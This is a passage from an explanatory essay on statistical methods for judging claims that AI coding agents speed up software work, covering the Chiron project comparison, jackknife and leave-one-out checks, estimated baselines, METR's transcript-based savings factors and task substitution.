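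When Bertrand and colleagues treated every woman as an independent observation, they found a significant effect of the imaginary laws in 67.5% of the trials. Women in the same state and year share a local economy, so the researchers next averaged their wages into one figure per state and year, but the false-positive rate fell only to about 44%. Serial correlation caused most of the remaining false positives, because a state with high wages in one year tends to have them in the next, and a law stays in force once passed. When the researchers switched the imaginary laws on and off at random from year to year, the rate dropped to 5%.

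The false effects averaged about 2% of wages, large enough for an economist to take seriously. Of the 92 published papers that Bertrand and colleagues surveyed, 65 could have been affected by serial correlation, and five had tried to correct for it.

Four of those five had estimated the correlation and adjusted for it by formula, which turned out to be the worst remedy. It still gave 24% false positives in the simulations, partly because short series make the correlation look too low. When the true correlation was 0.8, the average estimate was 0.62. Other remedies did better, but most needed many states.

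| False positives at the 5% level | 50 states | 20 states | 10 states | 6 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction for serial correlation | 49% | 39% | 44% | 38% |
| Resampling whole states (block bootstrap) | 6.5% | 13% | 22.5% | 43.5% |
| Allowing any correlation within a state (clustering) | 6.3% | 5.8% | 8% | 11.5% |
| One average before and one after, with a small-sample threshold | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

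The simplest remedy, in the last row, performed best. It reduces the yearly data to two numbers per state. However, its power, or chance of detecting a real effect, is low. When the researchers added a 2% effect to the data, the method detected it 16% of the time with 50 states and 6.5% of the time with ten. An earlier version of the paper also recommends comparing the real estimate with the estimates for many placebo laws. Bertrand and colleagues found that this works with any number of groups, though the reasoning behind it comes from random assignment.

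None of this helps the Chiron comparison. The simulations used at least six groups, while Chiron has only three projects. Half of the states in the simulations had no law, so anything that affected the whole country in a given year cancelled out. Chiron has no such comparison group, because all three projects changed method.

### A t-test and a sign test on V4

Anyone who still wants to run a significance test can follow the remedy in the last row and use a single before-after ratio for each project. V4 took 0.24, 0.245 and 0.333 times as long as the baseline in the three projects. A paired t-test compares the average change with the variation between projects. Because ratios multiply, the test uses their natural logarithms, which are −1.427, −1.406 and −1.099.

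The log ratios have a mean of −1.311 and a standard deviation of 0.184. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of three gives a standard error of 0.106, and dividing the mean by that gives a t of about −12.3. With two degrees of freedom, p is about 0.007. Converting back from logarithms gives a geometric mean ratio of 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.43, which corresponds to a speedup of between 2.3 and 5.9 times.

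With two degrees of freedom, the interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side of the estimate. The large-sample threshold of 1.96 would have given a range of 0.22 to 0.33, which is too narrow. Alvarez and colleagues simulated a related mistake, applying a standard large-sample test to a few treated units and 100 untreated ones when there was no effect. The test gave false positives 84% of the time with one treated unit, 22% with three and 15% with five.

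A sign test uses only the direction of each change. If V4 made no difference and each project were equally likely to come out faster or slower, all three would be faster one time in eight and all three slower one time in eight. The two-sided p-value is therefore 0.25, the smallest possible with three projects. A study needs at least six projects, all changing in the same direction, to get below 0.05.

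The two tests disagree because the sign test considers only whether V4 saved time on each project, not how much. It would give 0.25 even if V4 had saved a single hour on each. The t-test also uses the size and similarity of the savings, but it assumes that the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, and three ratios are too few to confirm that. One more project on which V4 saved no time would raise the t-test's p-value from 0.007 to 0.06.

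A project's duration is the sum of the times taken by many small tasks, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Alvarez and colleagues point out that this argument for assuming a normal distribution fails if a common shock can hit the whole project. For example, a customer who takes a month to answer questions delays every task that depends on the answers.

Neither test addresses confounding, because both assess only whether the durations differ by more than chance would explain. A small p-value can therefore be misleading. For example, the same t-test comparing V1 with the baseline gives p = 0.016 in favour of V1, with a geometric mean ratio of 0.78. But V1 delivered much less of each release, and correcting for coverage turns the saving into a loss in all three projects.

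### Should the study have reported a test?

A p-value requires a random process that could have turned out differently. In a survey, the researcher could have drawn other people, and in an experiment, chance could have put people in other groups. Nobody drew Taller's three projects from a list of possible projects or assigned the versions at random. On this view, a p-value for Chiron describes a random process that never took place.

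Alvarez and colleagues give a reply that goes back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who argued in 1944 that a whole population can count as a sample because the decisions behind its outcomes could have been different. Germany reunified only once, but its economy could have developed in many ways afterwards. Likewise, an obscure bug might have delayed the bank migration by a week. It therefore makes sense to speak of luck in a single project, but the analyst still has to rely on assumptions to estimate how much there was.

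Small studies usually have too little power, but a fourfold difference is large enough for the t-test to detect with only three projects. The more serious objection is to the test's assumptions. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, describes a p-value as a measure of how incompatible the data are with a specified model. The model includes the assumptions as well as the hypothesis of no effect, so a small p-value may mean only that an assumption is wrong. For Chiron, the assumption of independence was doubtful before anyone ran the test.

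People who want to leave tests out also worry that tests give false assurance. A manager may read p = 0.007 as a 99.3% chance that the platform works, although the statement rejects that reading. Five versions also allow ten pairwise comparisons on each of three measures (duration, issues and coverage), or thirty in all. If an author reported only the most impressive one, its p-value would be impossible to interpret, according to Wasserstein and Lazar.

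The main argument for significance tests is that readers need some idea of the noise. Without an interval, a speedup of 3.87 looks accurate to two decimal places. The t-test's range of 2.3 to 5.9 shows much more uncertainty, even though it leaves out every shared error. Davies and Gray (2015), in *Don't let spurious accusations of pseudoreplication limit our ability to learn*, make a related case for ecology, where a fire or flood may strike a single site and no one can repeat it. They argue that if reviewers reject every analysis of such events, scientists lose what they could have learned from them.

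Leaving out significance tests does not prevent causal claims either. Armesto and Kolb state that they avoid causal language, but they also write that "V4 improves delivery" by producing better outputs and catching defects earlier. Vilas Boas and colleagues call their analysis descriptive, yet they conclude in their abstract that AI "multiplies the throughput of the experienced engineer who remains". A formal analysis would at least require researchers to state their assumptions, which others could then challenge. One objection is that many readers skip the assumptions and remember the p-value, so a test could make an unjustified causal claim more persuasive.

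The American Statistical Association's statement warns against basing scientific conclusions or business decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. It does not endorse a ban on p-values, which the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* had introduced a year earlier. Alvarez and colleagues advise researchers with few treated units to be open about the extra assumptions they need. They also suggest reporting the largest p-value from several methods whose assumptions seem reasonable, though they warn that an overly cautious method can make the result useless. That would happen here, because including the sign test would fix the reported p-value at 0.25.

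Leaving p-values out of the Chiron study was the right decision, because hardly anyone doubts that the recorded durations differ by more than luck. Leaving out the interval is harder to defend. An interval labelled as the variation between three projects, with shared errors excluded, would have given readers a minimum for the uncertainty.

### Cells, bounds and priors

The fifteen cells that Armesto and Kolb published are more useful than any single test. They show the size of the effect in each project, and every calculation above depends on them.

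Researchers can also calculate how much of the effect would remain under a stated bias. Suppose that familiarity with the old code, more favourable record-keeping and similar influences would have shortened all three projects by some percentage without any agents. Dividing the t-test's results by the fraction of project time left after that reduction gives the ratio that would be attributable to the agents.

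| Reduction from causes other than agents | Ratio left for the agents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.27 | 0.17 to 0.43 |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| 57% | 0.63 | 0.40 to 1.00 |
| 73% | 1.00 | 0.63 to 1.58 |

Other causes would have to cut the time by 57% for the interval to include no effect, and by 73% to explain the whole average saving. Readers can then debate whether a second or fifth pass through the same code could plausibly save that much.

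Bayesian methods, which Wasserstein and Lazar list among the alternatives to p-values, make such a judgement part of the calculation. The analyst describes in advance which effects are plausible, using a probability distribution called a prior, and then updates it with the data. Lazic and colleagues propose a Bayesian approach for pseudoreplicated experiments in biology. A simple version for Chiron needs two priors, one for the agents' effect and one for the error that all the projects share.

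A sceptic might start from no effect and give a 95% probability to ratios between 0.38 and 2.7. Someone more open-minded might widen that range to 0.14–7.1. Suppose the shared error would typically change all the ratios by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The table treats the variation between projects as known, so its intervals are somewhat too narrow.

| Prior for the agents' effect | Typical shared error | Estimated ratio | 95% interval |
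|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | None | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 |
| Sceptical | Factor of 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Open-minded | Factor of 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.15 to 0.69 |

Allowing for shared error reduces the sceptic's estimate of the speedup from about 3.5 times to 2.2 times. The factor of 1.5 is a judgement that can't be tested with the data in the fifteen cells. A reader who disagrees with it can substitute another value and repeat the calculation.

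## Recalculating the result without each project in turn

With only three projects, a single unusual one could produce most of the result. Armesto and Kolb checked for this by recalculating V4's duration ratio three times, leaving out a different project each time. This check is called leave-one-project-out aggregation and needs only the six project durations.

Leaving out the bank removes 10 weeks from the baseline total and 2.4 weeks from the V4 total, so the ratio of V4 to baseline weeks becomes (9.3 − 2.4) / (36.0 − 10.0) = 6.9 / 26.0 = 0.265. Putting the bank back and leaving out the accounting system gives the next ratio, calculated the same way.

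| Projects included | Baseline weeks | V4 weeks | Duration ratio | Coverage gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 36.0 | 9.3 | 0.258 | 13.4 |
| Without Bank | 26.0 | 6.9 | 0.265 | 13.9 |
| Without ACAS | 16.0 | 4.4 | 0.275 | 7.8 |
| Without Mortgage | 30.0 | 7.3 | 0.243 | 14.3 |

The check works well for detecting a result that depends on one bad record. If somebody had typed the bank's baseline as 100 weeks instead of 10, the full ratio would have been 0.07, and leaving out the bank would have raised it to 0.265, a change large enough to prompt a review of the records.

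For the actual durations, the check could not have shown a speedup below three, whichever projects were included. The three projects have ratios of 0.24, 0.245 and 0.333, and the ratio for any group of projects lies between the lowest and highest ratios of its members.

In a large dataset, leaving out one observation at a time may not be enough, because a few observations together can determine the result. Trying every group of four among 400 observations would take more than a billion reanalyses. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) therefore estimates how much each observation contributes and removes the most influential ones together. Removing less than 1% of the data could reverse results from several economics papers, even where the standard errors were small. In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations changed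 the sign of the estimated average effect on household profit.

The gain in coverage is more sensitive than the gain in speed to which projects are included. It falls from 13.4 percentage points to 7.8 without ACAS, which had both the largest gain (15 points, against 10 for the bank and 5 for the mortgage application) and 78% of the baseline tasks used as weights. Coverage rose in every project, so the average gain stays positive whichever one is left out. Counting the three projects equally gives a gain of 10 points.

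### A ratio of sums or a mean of ratios

Adding up the weeks before dividing weights each project by its baseline duration, so ACAS gets 56% of the weight, the bank 28% and the mortgage application 17%. Calculating each project's ratio first and taking the plain average weights them equally and gives (0.240 + 0.245 + 0.333) / 3 = 0.273.

The ratio of sums is the right figure for a company that wants to know how much time it would save across a portfolio like this one, since a week saved on the accounting system matters as much to it as a week saved on the bank. An equal-weight average treats each project as one example, so it suits a manager who wants to know the percentage of time saved on a typical project.

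If the saving depends on project size, the mix of projects matters more than the choice of average. A company with one system like ACAS and ten like the mortgage application would need 80 weeks by traditional methods and 24.9 with V4, a ratio of 0.31.

Health economists face the same choice when they divide the cost of a treatment by its benefit. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) shows that the ratio of mean cost to mean effect follows from the theory of cost-effectiveness analysis.

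Computer scientists have argued about it for decades, because they need to summarise a machine's speed on many programs. Nematallah (2026), in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*, proposes choosing the average according to which changes matter. If every saved hour counts equally, the overall speedup is a weighted harmonic mean, with each part weighted by its share of the original time. For Chiron, this means

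1 / (0.278/4.17 + 0.556/4.08 + 0.167/3.00) = 3.87

which is the speedup that the ratio of sums gives.

Nematallah recommends the geometric mean when equal percentage changes should count equally. For the three duration ratios, it is 0.270. The plain average depends on which time is the numerator. Averaging the duration ratios and inverting gives a speedup of 3.67, while averaging the speedups directly gives 3.75. The geometric mean gives 3.71 either way. Fleming and Wallace recommended it for such data in 1986, in *How not to lie with statistics*.

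But the geometric mean does not predict total time. *IMD4 Choosing the Right Mean*, a text used in a Northeastern University course, describes two computers that tie on the geometric mean even though one takes 9.1 times as long as the other to run the same two programs. Their total times would be equal only if someone ran the first program 100 times as often as the second.

### The jackknife

The recalculated ratios can also provide a standard error, through a method called the jackknife. Maurice Quenouille developed the method in 1949. John Tukey suggested using it for standard errors in 1958, according to *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023).

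Researchers usually leave out one observation at a time. When observations come in related groups, or clusters, they leave out a whole cluster. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models*, give a formula that becomes, for a single ratio,

standard error = √[ (G − 1)/G × the sum of (r₍g₎ − r̄)² ]

Here G is the number of projects, r₍g₎ is the ratio without project g, and r̄ is the average of the recalculated ratios. For Chiron, r̄ is 0.2612. The three ratios differ from it by 0.0041, 0.0138 and −0.0179, and their squares add up to 0.000527. Multiplying by 2/3 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.019.

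The range of the recalculated ratios, 0.243 to 0.275, is much too narrow to use as a margin of error, because any two recalculations share a project. Leaving one project out of a plain average of three moves the average by only half that project's distance from it. With a hundred projects, it would move by a ninety-ninth of the distance, so the recalculated averages would almost always be close together. The jackknife formula corrects for this overlap. With the threshold of 4.30 for two degrees of freedom, it gives a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.34, about five times as wide as the range.

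Even this interval is unreliable, because its standard error is estimated from only three projects. If the projects were independent and equally large, with normally distributed errors, a 95% interval for the true standard error would run from about 0.010 to 0.12. At the upper end, the study's estimate of the speedup would be very imprecise.

The projects also differ greatly in size, although the factor (G − 1)/G assumes they are equal. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests can be very unreliable when one cluster is much larger than the rest. They distinguish a cluster's leverage, which is its potential to change the result, from its influence, which is the change it actually makes. ACAS has the most leverage, and leaving it out raises the ratio by 0.017. The mortgage application has less than a third of the weight of ACAS, but leaving it out still lowers the ratio by 0.015, because its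 own ratio is well above those of the other two.

Their software also reports an effective number of clusters, which is lower than the actual number when a few clusters dominate. Applying the same formula to the projects' shares of the weight gives 2.4 effective projects for duration and 1.6 for coverage.

*Estimation and exclusion restrictions in clustered linear models* (2025) cites a 1981 proof by Efron and Stein that the jackknife tends to overstate the variance for independent data, which makes it cautious. In simulations, Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, found that it made tests of policy effects much more reliable, but that problems remained in some settings where only a few clusters had received the treatment.

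### The same error in every baseline

Like the t-test, the jackknife does not detect errors that all the projects share. Suppose staff overstated all three traditional durations, and the true figures were 30% lower, at 7, 14 and 4.2 weeks instead of 10, 20 and 6. The total would be 25.2 weeks, and V4's ratio would be 9.3 / 25.2 = 0.369, a speedup of 2.7 times instead of 3.9.

| Projects included | Ratio as published | If true baselines were 30% lower | If true baselines were 74.2% lower |
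|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.258 | 0.369 | 1.000 |
| Without Bank | 0.265 | 0.379 | 1.027 |
| Without ACAS | 0.275 | 0.393 | 1.065 |
| Without Mortgage | 0.243 | 0.348 | 0.942 |

The figures vary by the same proportion in every column. Lowering every baseline by 30% divides every ratio by 0.7, whichever projects are included, so if the baselines were that much too high, the published ratios would all be too low by the same factor. The standard error grows by that factor too, so it stays at about 7% of the ratio. In the last column V4 saves no time, but leaving out projects still changes the ratio by less than 7%.

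Leaving out data can reveal an error only if the remaining data are free of it, and this limitation also applies to reviews that combine many studies. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 estimates of how AI coding tools affect productivity, from 14 studies published between 2022 and 2025. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, and it stayed between 0.24 and 0.38 whichever study was left out.

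But the average effect was 0.08 in studies with a lower risk of bias and 0.50 in those with a higher risk. That gap may be due to chance (p = 0.089). If it is real, the overall average of 0.33 is too high, and leaving out one flawed study at a time would not correct it because the others would remain. Maier and colleagues found clearer evidence that the setting mattered. The average effect was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects.

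### Checks for other kinds of error

Other recalculations of the Chiron figures test for different errors.

| Check | Result for V4 | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out one project | Ratio of 0.243 to 0.275 | One unusual or misrecorded project |
| Leave out V4 and use V3 instead | Ratio of 0.383 | Flattering figures for the newest version only |
| Leave out one stage | Ratio of 0.21 to 0.29 | Faulty records of one stage |
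| Change the projects' weights | Ratio of 0.240 to 0.333 | A result that depends on the mix of projects |
| Lower all the baselines | Speedup falls below two if they are more than 48% lower | Overstatement in every project |

Leaving out V1 or V2 would not change V4's ratio, which uses only V4 and the baseline. Without V4, there is still V3, which was 2.6 times as fast as the baseline, so the case for a large speedup doesn't depend on V4 alone. Without V3 as well, the best remaining version is V2, with a ratio of 0.73 and much lower coverage than the baseline.

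V4 saved the largest proportion of time in analysis and planning, the stages most susceptible to a learning effect. Without those two stages, the ratio rises to 0.33, so V4 was still three times as fast in implementation and validation. Leaving stages out cannot show the effect of a stage the study never counted, such as deployment. If deployment had taken two weeks per project under both methods, including it would have raised the full ratio from 0.258 to 0.36.

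Changing the baseline until the conclusion fails is the only check in the table that addresses an error in every project. V4 would be less than three times as fast if the true baseline total were below 27.9 weeks, 22.5% less than the recorded 36. It would be less than twice as fast if the total were below 18.6 weeks.

Epidemiologists use a similar method. *Assessing Uncontrolled Confounding in Associations of Being Overweight With All-Cause Mortality* calculates how strong confounders would have to be, across all the studies in a meta-analysis, to reduce the combined result to no effect.

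With richer data, researchers can design a check for each rival explanation. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) found that engineers' output of pull requests rose with their use of Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant. The increase was steepest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, whereas it should have been steepest for small ones if engineers had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. Leaving out changes to configuration and documentation strengthened the pattern, which should have weakened if engineers had shifted to easier work. Placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none, address other explanations.

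For Chiron, the likelihood of an overstated baseline depends on how somebody arrived at the 10, 20 and 6 weeks.

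## Baselines that are estimated or recalled

Staff at Taller may have misremembered how long traditional projects took. In other studies, nobody did the work without agents, so the baseline is someone's estimate of how long it would have taken.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Horizontal Layering to Vertical Integration*, report a 33-fold saving on this basis. They put the traditional effort of building a customer relationship management system at about 50 person-months, while one engineer using AI agents built it in a month and a half.

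### Six people for eight months

Zhang and colleagues reach 50 person-months by assuming that an architect, a product manager, three developers and one person for testing and operations work for about eight months, then rounding up from 48. They say a system of such complexity would typically require this. They list historical data and standard estimation models among their general methods, but name no past project or model calculation behind this figure.

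The other case has a better baseline. An established software company estimated that a business management platform would take 100 person-months. It based the estimate on records of similar projects and on function point analysis, which sizes software by what it does for its users. Four engineers using AI finished the platform in three months, or 12 person-months, so the estimate was about 8.3 times the actual effort.

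Most of the saving in both projects comes from using fewer people. The customer system took 1.5 months instead of an assumed eight, which is about five times as fast. The rest of its 33-fold saving comes from assuming a team of six. The business platform took three months instead of 6.5, which is 2.2 times as fast.

A six-person team is also the wrong counterfactual for measuring what the agents added, because its members form 15 pairs who may need to coordinate. Zhang and colleagues credit part of the gain to avoiding that coordination by having one engineer work alone. If the same engineer could have built the system alone in a year without AI, the agents made the work eight times as fast, and the decision not to hire a team accounts for the remaining factor of four.

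### A plan for a four-person squad

The Itaú Unibanco project has firmer evidence for both the baseline and the actual work, because the historical figures come from comparable projects in the same product area and the bank's delivery platform recorded the actual work. The bank had planned for a squad of four to build a digital signature platform over six three-week work periods. Vilas Boas and colleagues report that one engineer with four AI agents delivered its five features in three periods, halving the time relative to the team's historical baseline and cutting direct staffing costs by more than 85%. The engineer worked nine person-weeks instead of the planned 72, an eightfold reduction.

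The plan was still a forecast, and may have included a margin for delays that the squad would not have needed. The engineer had more than eight years' experience, four of them with the bank's own technology, and might have beaten the squad's average without agents. Other people also contributed, including an accessibility specialist who signed off each feature. If they put in three person-weeks under either method, the reduction in effort is 75 / 12, or about sixfold.

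In both studies the actual effort is fixed, so the result moves in exact proportion to the baseline.

| Project | Assumed work without agents | Saving in effort | Speedup in elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer system | 6 people, 8 months | 32 times | 5.3 times |
| Customer system | 6 people, 4 months | 16 times | 2.7 times |
| Customer system | 3 people, 4 months | 8 times | 2.7 times |
| Customer system | 1 person, 6 months | 4 times | 4 times |
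| Bank platform | 4 people, 18 weeks | 8 times | 2 times |
| Bank platform | 4 people, 12 weeks | 5.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Bank platform | 2 people, 18 weeks | 4 times | 2 times |

Baselines this far apart are quite possible, because prices varied sixfold among the four Norwegian companies that built the same system. Estimates of effort may vary less than prices, which also reflect how much a company wants the contract. But if the baseline of 50 person-months were six times too high, the 33-fold saving would fall to 5.5-fold.

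The bank's records also show, without an assumed baseline, that lead time stayed between 15 and 20 days while the engineer's hourly output rose. Vilas Boas and colleagues think approval windows, accessibility checks and handoffs determined lead time, and the agents did not shorten those.

### A language model as the estimator

People who estimate the baseline for their own project often want a particular answer. In February 2026 METR tried giving the job to a language model. The study used 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which seven members of METR's technical staff had produced in January. It calculated a savings factor for each person and day:

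savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, however many agents the person was using. One short message therefore added ten minutes, and twenty minutes of reading the agent's code without typing a message added nothing.

The time the work would have taken without AI was estimated in two steps. GPT-4o first summarised what the agent had done in each session, keeping the changes to the code. GPT-5 then identified which requests had succeeded and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the same output. It was instructed to count no time for failed or abandoned work, setting up the agent, or fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced.

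METR checked the model against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated 26 of their own sessions, and one estimated another eight from the resulting pull requests and issues. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.83.

That correlation means the model ranked tasks much as people did, but it would have been just as high if the model had doubled every estimate. In most of the 34 cases, the model's estimate was longer than the human one. The people were also estimating, and nobody repeated a task without AI, so the check could not reveal an error common to both sets of estimates.

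| Staff member | Savings factor | Hours a day with Claude Code | Average number of main agents running |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| B | 6.3 | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| C | 5.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 |
| D | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| E | 3.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| F | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| G | 2.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Including the uncertainty around each figure, the savings factors range from about 1.5 to 13. The highest comes from one person, who often had more than ten terminal sessions open and wrote plans detailed enough for agents to work alone for an hour or more. People who ran more agents at once had higher savings factors, but data from seven people can't show that running more agents caused the savings.

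METR considers the factors a soft upper bound on the real gain. The model estimated how long a general experienced engineer would take, but the staff mostly did work they specialised in and would have finished sooner than that engineer. It also assessed each session separately, so its estimates could include work that a later session undid. When several staff members estimated their own savings over a few days, all their figures were below the model's.

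### Days with more than 24 hours of work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applied a similar method to the public code repository of OpenAI's Codex. The group had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI, and used the middle estimate. It then calculated the daily total of these hours for each of 41 core contributors.

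In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these contributor-days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, compared with 2% a year earlier. No engineer can do that much unaided, so on such days either AI did part of the work or the estimate is wrong. The estimate may well be wrong, because although the models ranked the pull requests almost identically, their highest estimate for the median pull request was 2.5 times their lowest. One model could estimate 10 hours of work for a day that another puts at 25.

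The rise over time is better evidence than the level, because the same models judged every quarter and a constant bias would affect all quarters alike. But the 2% represents only two days out of 101, and the share was lower in the next two quarters, at 0.7% and 1.0%, before it rose. If agents have made code wordier, the models may have counted the extra code as extra work. And since Epoch AI did not know how many hours the contributors worked, its figures do not measure a speedup.

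Another reason Epoch AI calls its estimate an upper bound is that, without AI, the engineers would have built less, or built something else, instead of spending all those hours producing the same code.

### The dashboard that was not worth 20 hours

Suppose a researcher has an agent build a dashboard in one hour. Writing it by hand would have taken 20 hours, and she would never have bothered. A model's estimate from the transcript would be 20 hours of work, which would suggest that the agent saved her 19. But she did not get 19 hours back, because without the agent she would have spent that one hour on her ordinary work.

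She would not have given up 20 hours of ordinary work for the dashboard, so it is worth less than that to her. She did give up one hour, so she presumably thought it was worth at least that much. If it is worth two hours of ordinary work to her, the agent gave her a net gain worth one hour of ordinary work.

Over a 40-hour week in which she does everything else as before, the two ways of counting give very different results:

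- by time: (39 + 20) / 40 = 1.48, an apparent gain of 48%
- by value: (39 + 2) / 40 = 1.03, a gain of about 3%

This shift towards work that AI has made faster is called task substitution. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) uses "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because it has become quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would once have taken. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check.

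METR separates three measures of the gain. The first compares how long the tasks people did before AI would take with and without it. The second makes the same comparison for the tasks people choose once they have AI. The third compares the value of what people produce.

In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, and each document or pull request takes an hour. An agent then halves the time for a pull request. The old day's work, four documents and four pull requests, now takes six hours, a gain of 8/6 = 1.33. If the engineer still spends half the day on each, the new day's work is four documents and eight pull requests. That would have taken 12 hours without the agent, a gain of 12/8 = 1.50.

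The gain in value depends on how well extra pull requests make up for missing documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, a factor of 1.41. The three measures differ more as the agent gets faster.

| Effect of the agent | Gain on old tasks | Gain in value | Gain on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests take half as long | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
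| Pull requests take a fifth as long (five hours before) | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |

Measuring the gain on the old tasks understates it because this leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that now takes less time. Measuring it on the new tasks overstates it because they include work that nobody would have chosen to do when it took longer. Economists have known since the 1920s that the same ordering occurs in price indices when shoppers switch to goods that have become cheaper.

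*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) models someone who divides a fixed amount of time between tasks to produce as much value as possible. Real people may misjudge where AI helps them, or use it even when they produce less now, to learn how to use it. METR accepts that the ordering could then reverse.

Transcripts and merged pull requests contain only new tasks, so estimates based on them can overstate savings in this way. One person in METR's validation sample would not have done 3.5 of eight pull requests without AI, and these made up about 47% of the estimated hours. If that work were worthless, the person's savings factor across the eight pull requests would fall by almost half. The work was probably worth something, so the correction should be smaller.

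The estimated gain also depends on whether it is calculated from the mix of work in a day with AI or a day before it. For example, someone might spend four hours coding with an agent, at a savings factor of four, and four hours in meetings. That day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the gain is 2.5. But if the person's eight-hour day before AI was also half coding, the work from that day would now take five hours, a gain of 1.6.

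Task substitution can also inflate the saving on a whole project. The customer system with the 33-fold saving was an internal project. If the company would never have assigned six people to it for eight months, the company did not save 48 person-months. This concern is weaker for the Brazilian bank, which had planned to assign a full squad to its platform.

### Asking 349 people about value

Surveys can also ask people about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

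The median answers to three such questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value, while the median answer about speed was 3 times. The difference is consistent with task substitution, although METR had expected a larger difference.

METR is cautious about the accuracy of the answers. In its experiment from early 2025, developers overestimated the effect of AI on their speed by about 40 percentage points. The answers to two of the questions about value also differed noticeably, though they should have been nearly the same. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match one month's work should have produced about half as much value without it.

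The sample was not representative either. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier experiment may have made them more realistic, or it may have made them overcorrect.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. These were extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about the median.

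Small surveys inside AI companies have further problems. METR (2026) found that a staff survey Anthropic had used in a risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. METR recommends asking about value instead of speed, and prioritising managers or productivity researchers over individual contributors.

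### When people will not work without AI

Estimated baselines are easy to obtain because transcripts accumulate as people work and a survey takes a few weeks. A company can use either method with hundreds of people, whereas an experiment requires a group to work without AI, and the company loses any output that AI would have added.

Transcripts also cover the people whom experiments increasingly miss. METR (2026) required developers to do some tasks without AI and found that 30% to 50% of them held back tasks they did not want to do that way. AI probably helps most on those tasks. Transcripts include them, and show people working as they normally do, including with several agents at once. METR's experiment in early 2025 had developers complete issues one at a time, which left little room to save time by running agents in parallel.

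Rough estimates can still reveal large differences. Estimates that are off by a factor of two or three cannot distinguish a 20% gain from none, but those in METR's study can distinguish a person whose assisted tasks go about twice as fast from one whose tasks go a hundred times as fast.

Companies could make the estimates more reliable with little effort. They could record each estimate before the work starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. They could also use the same method to estimate projects that people completed without agents. If those estimates were 40% too high on average, the company could divide its later baselines by 1.4. As a stricter test, METR suggests comparing its savings factors with the results of a randomised experiment on the same kind of work.

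When no single source is good enough, researchers can combine several. METR had access to internal data for about 11 weeks for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The evidence included the performance of released and unreleased models, the computing power used for training, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's own list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also includes analyses of how much AI speeds up the work and forecasts for a future model.

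METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Because progress in AI models also depends on computing power, the estimate does not show how much faster an individual engineer works.

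Anthropic's earlier rate of progress serves as the baseline for what would have happened without the acceleration. METR then judged how much of the acceleration came from AI, tentatively putting it at about 80%. METR takes no payment for such work, though Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies have given it access to their models. Outsiders cannot fully check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

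## Rollouts in one company with colleagues as the comparison group

If some developers start using an agent in March and others have not started yet, a company that logs everyone's pull requests can use the others' output to see how much developers produced that month without an agent. Nobody has to estimate, or ask a model to estimate, how long the work would have taken without one.

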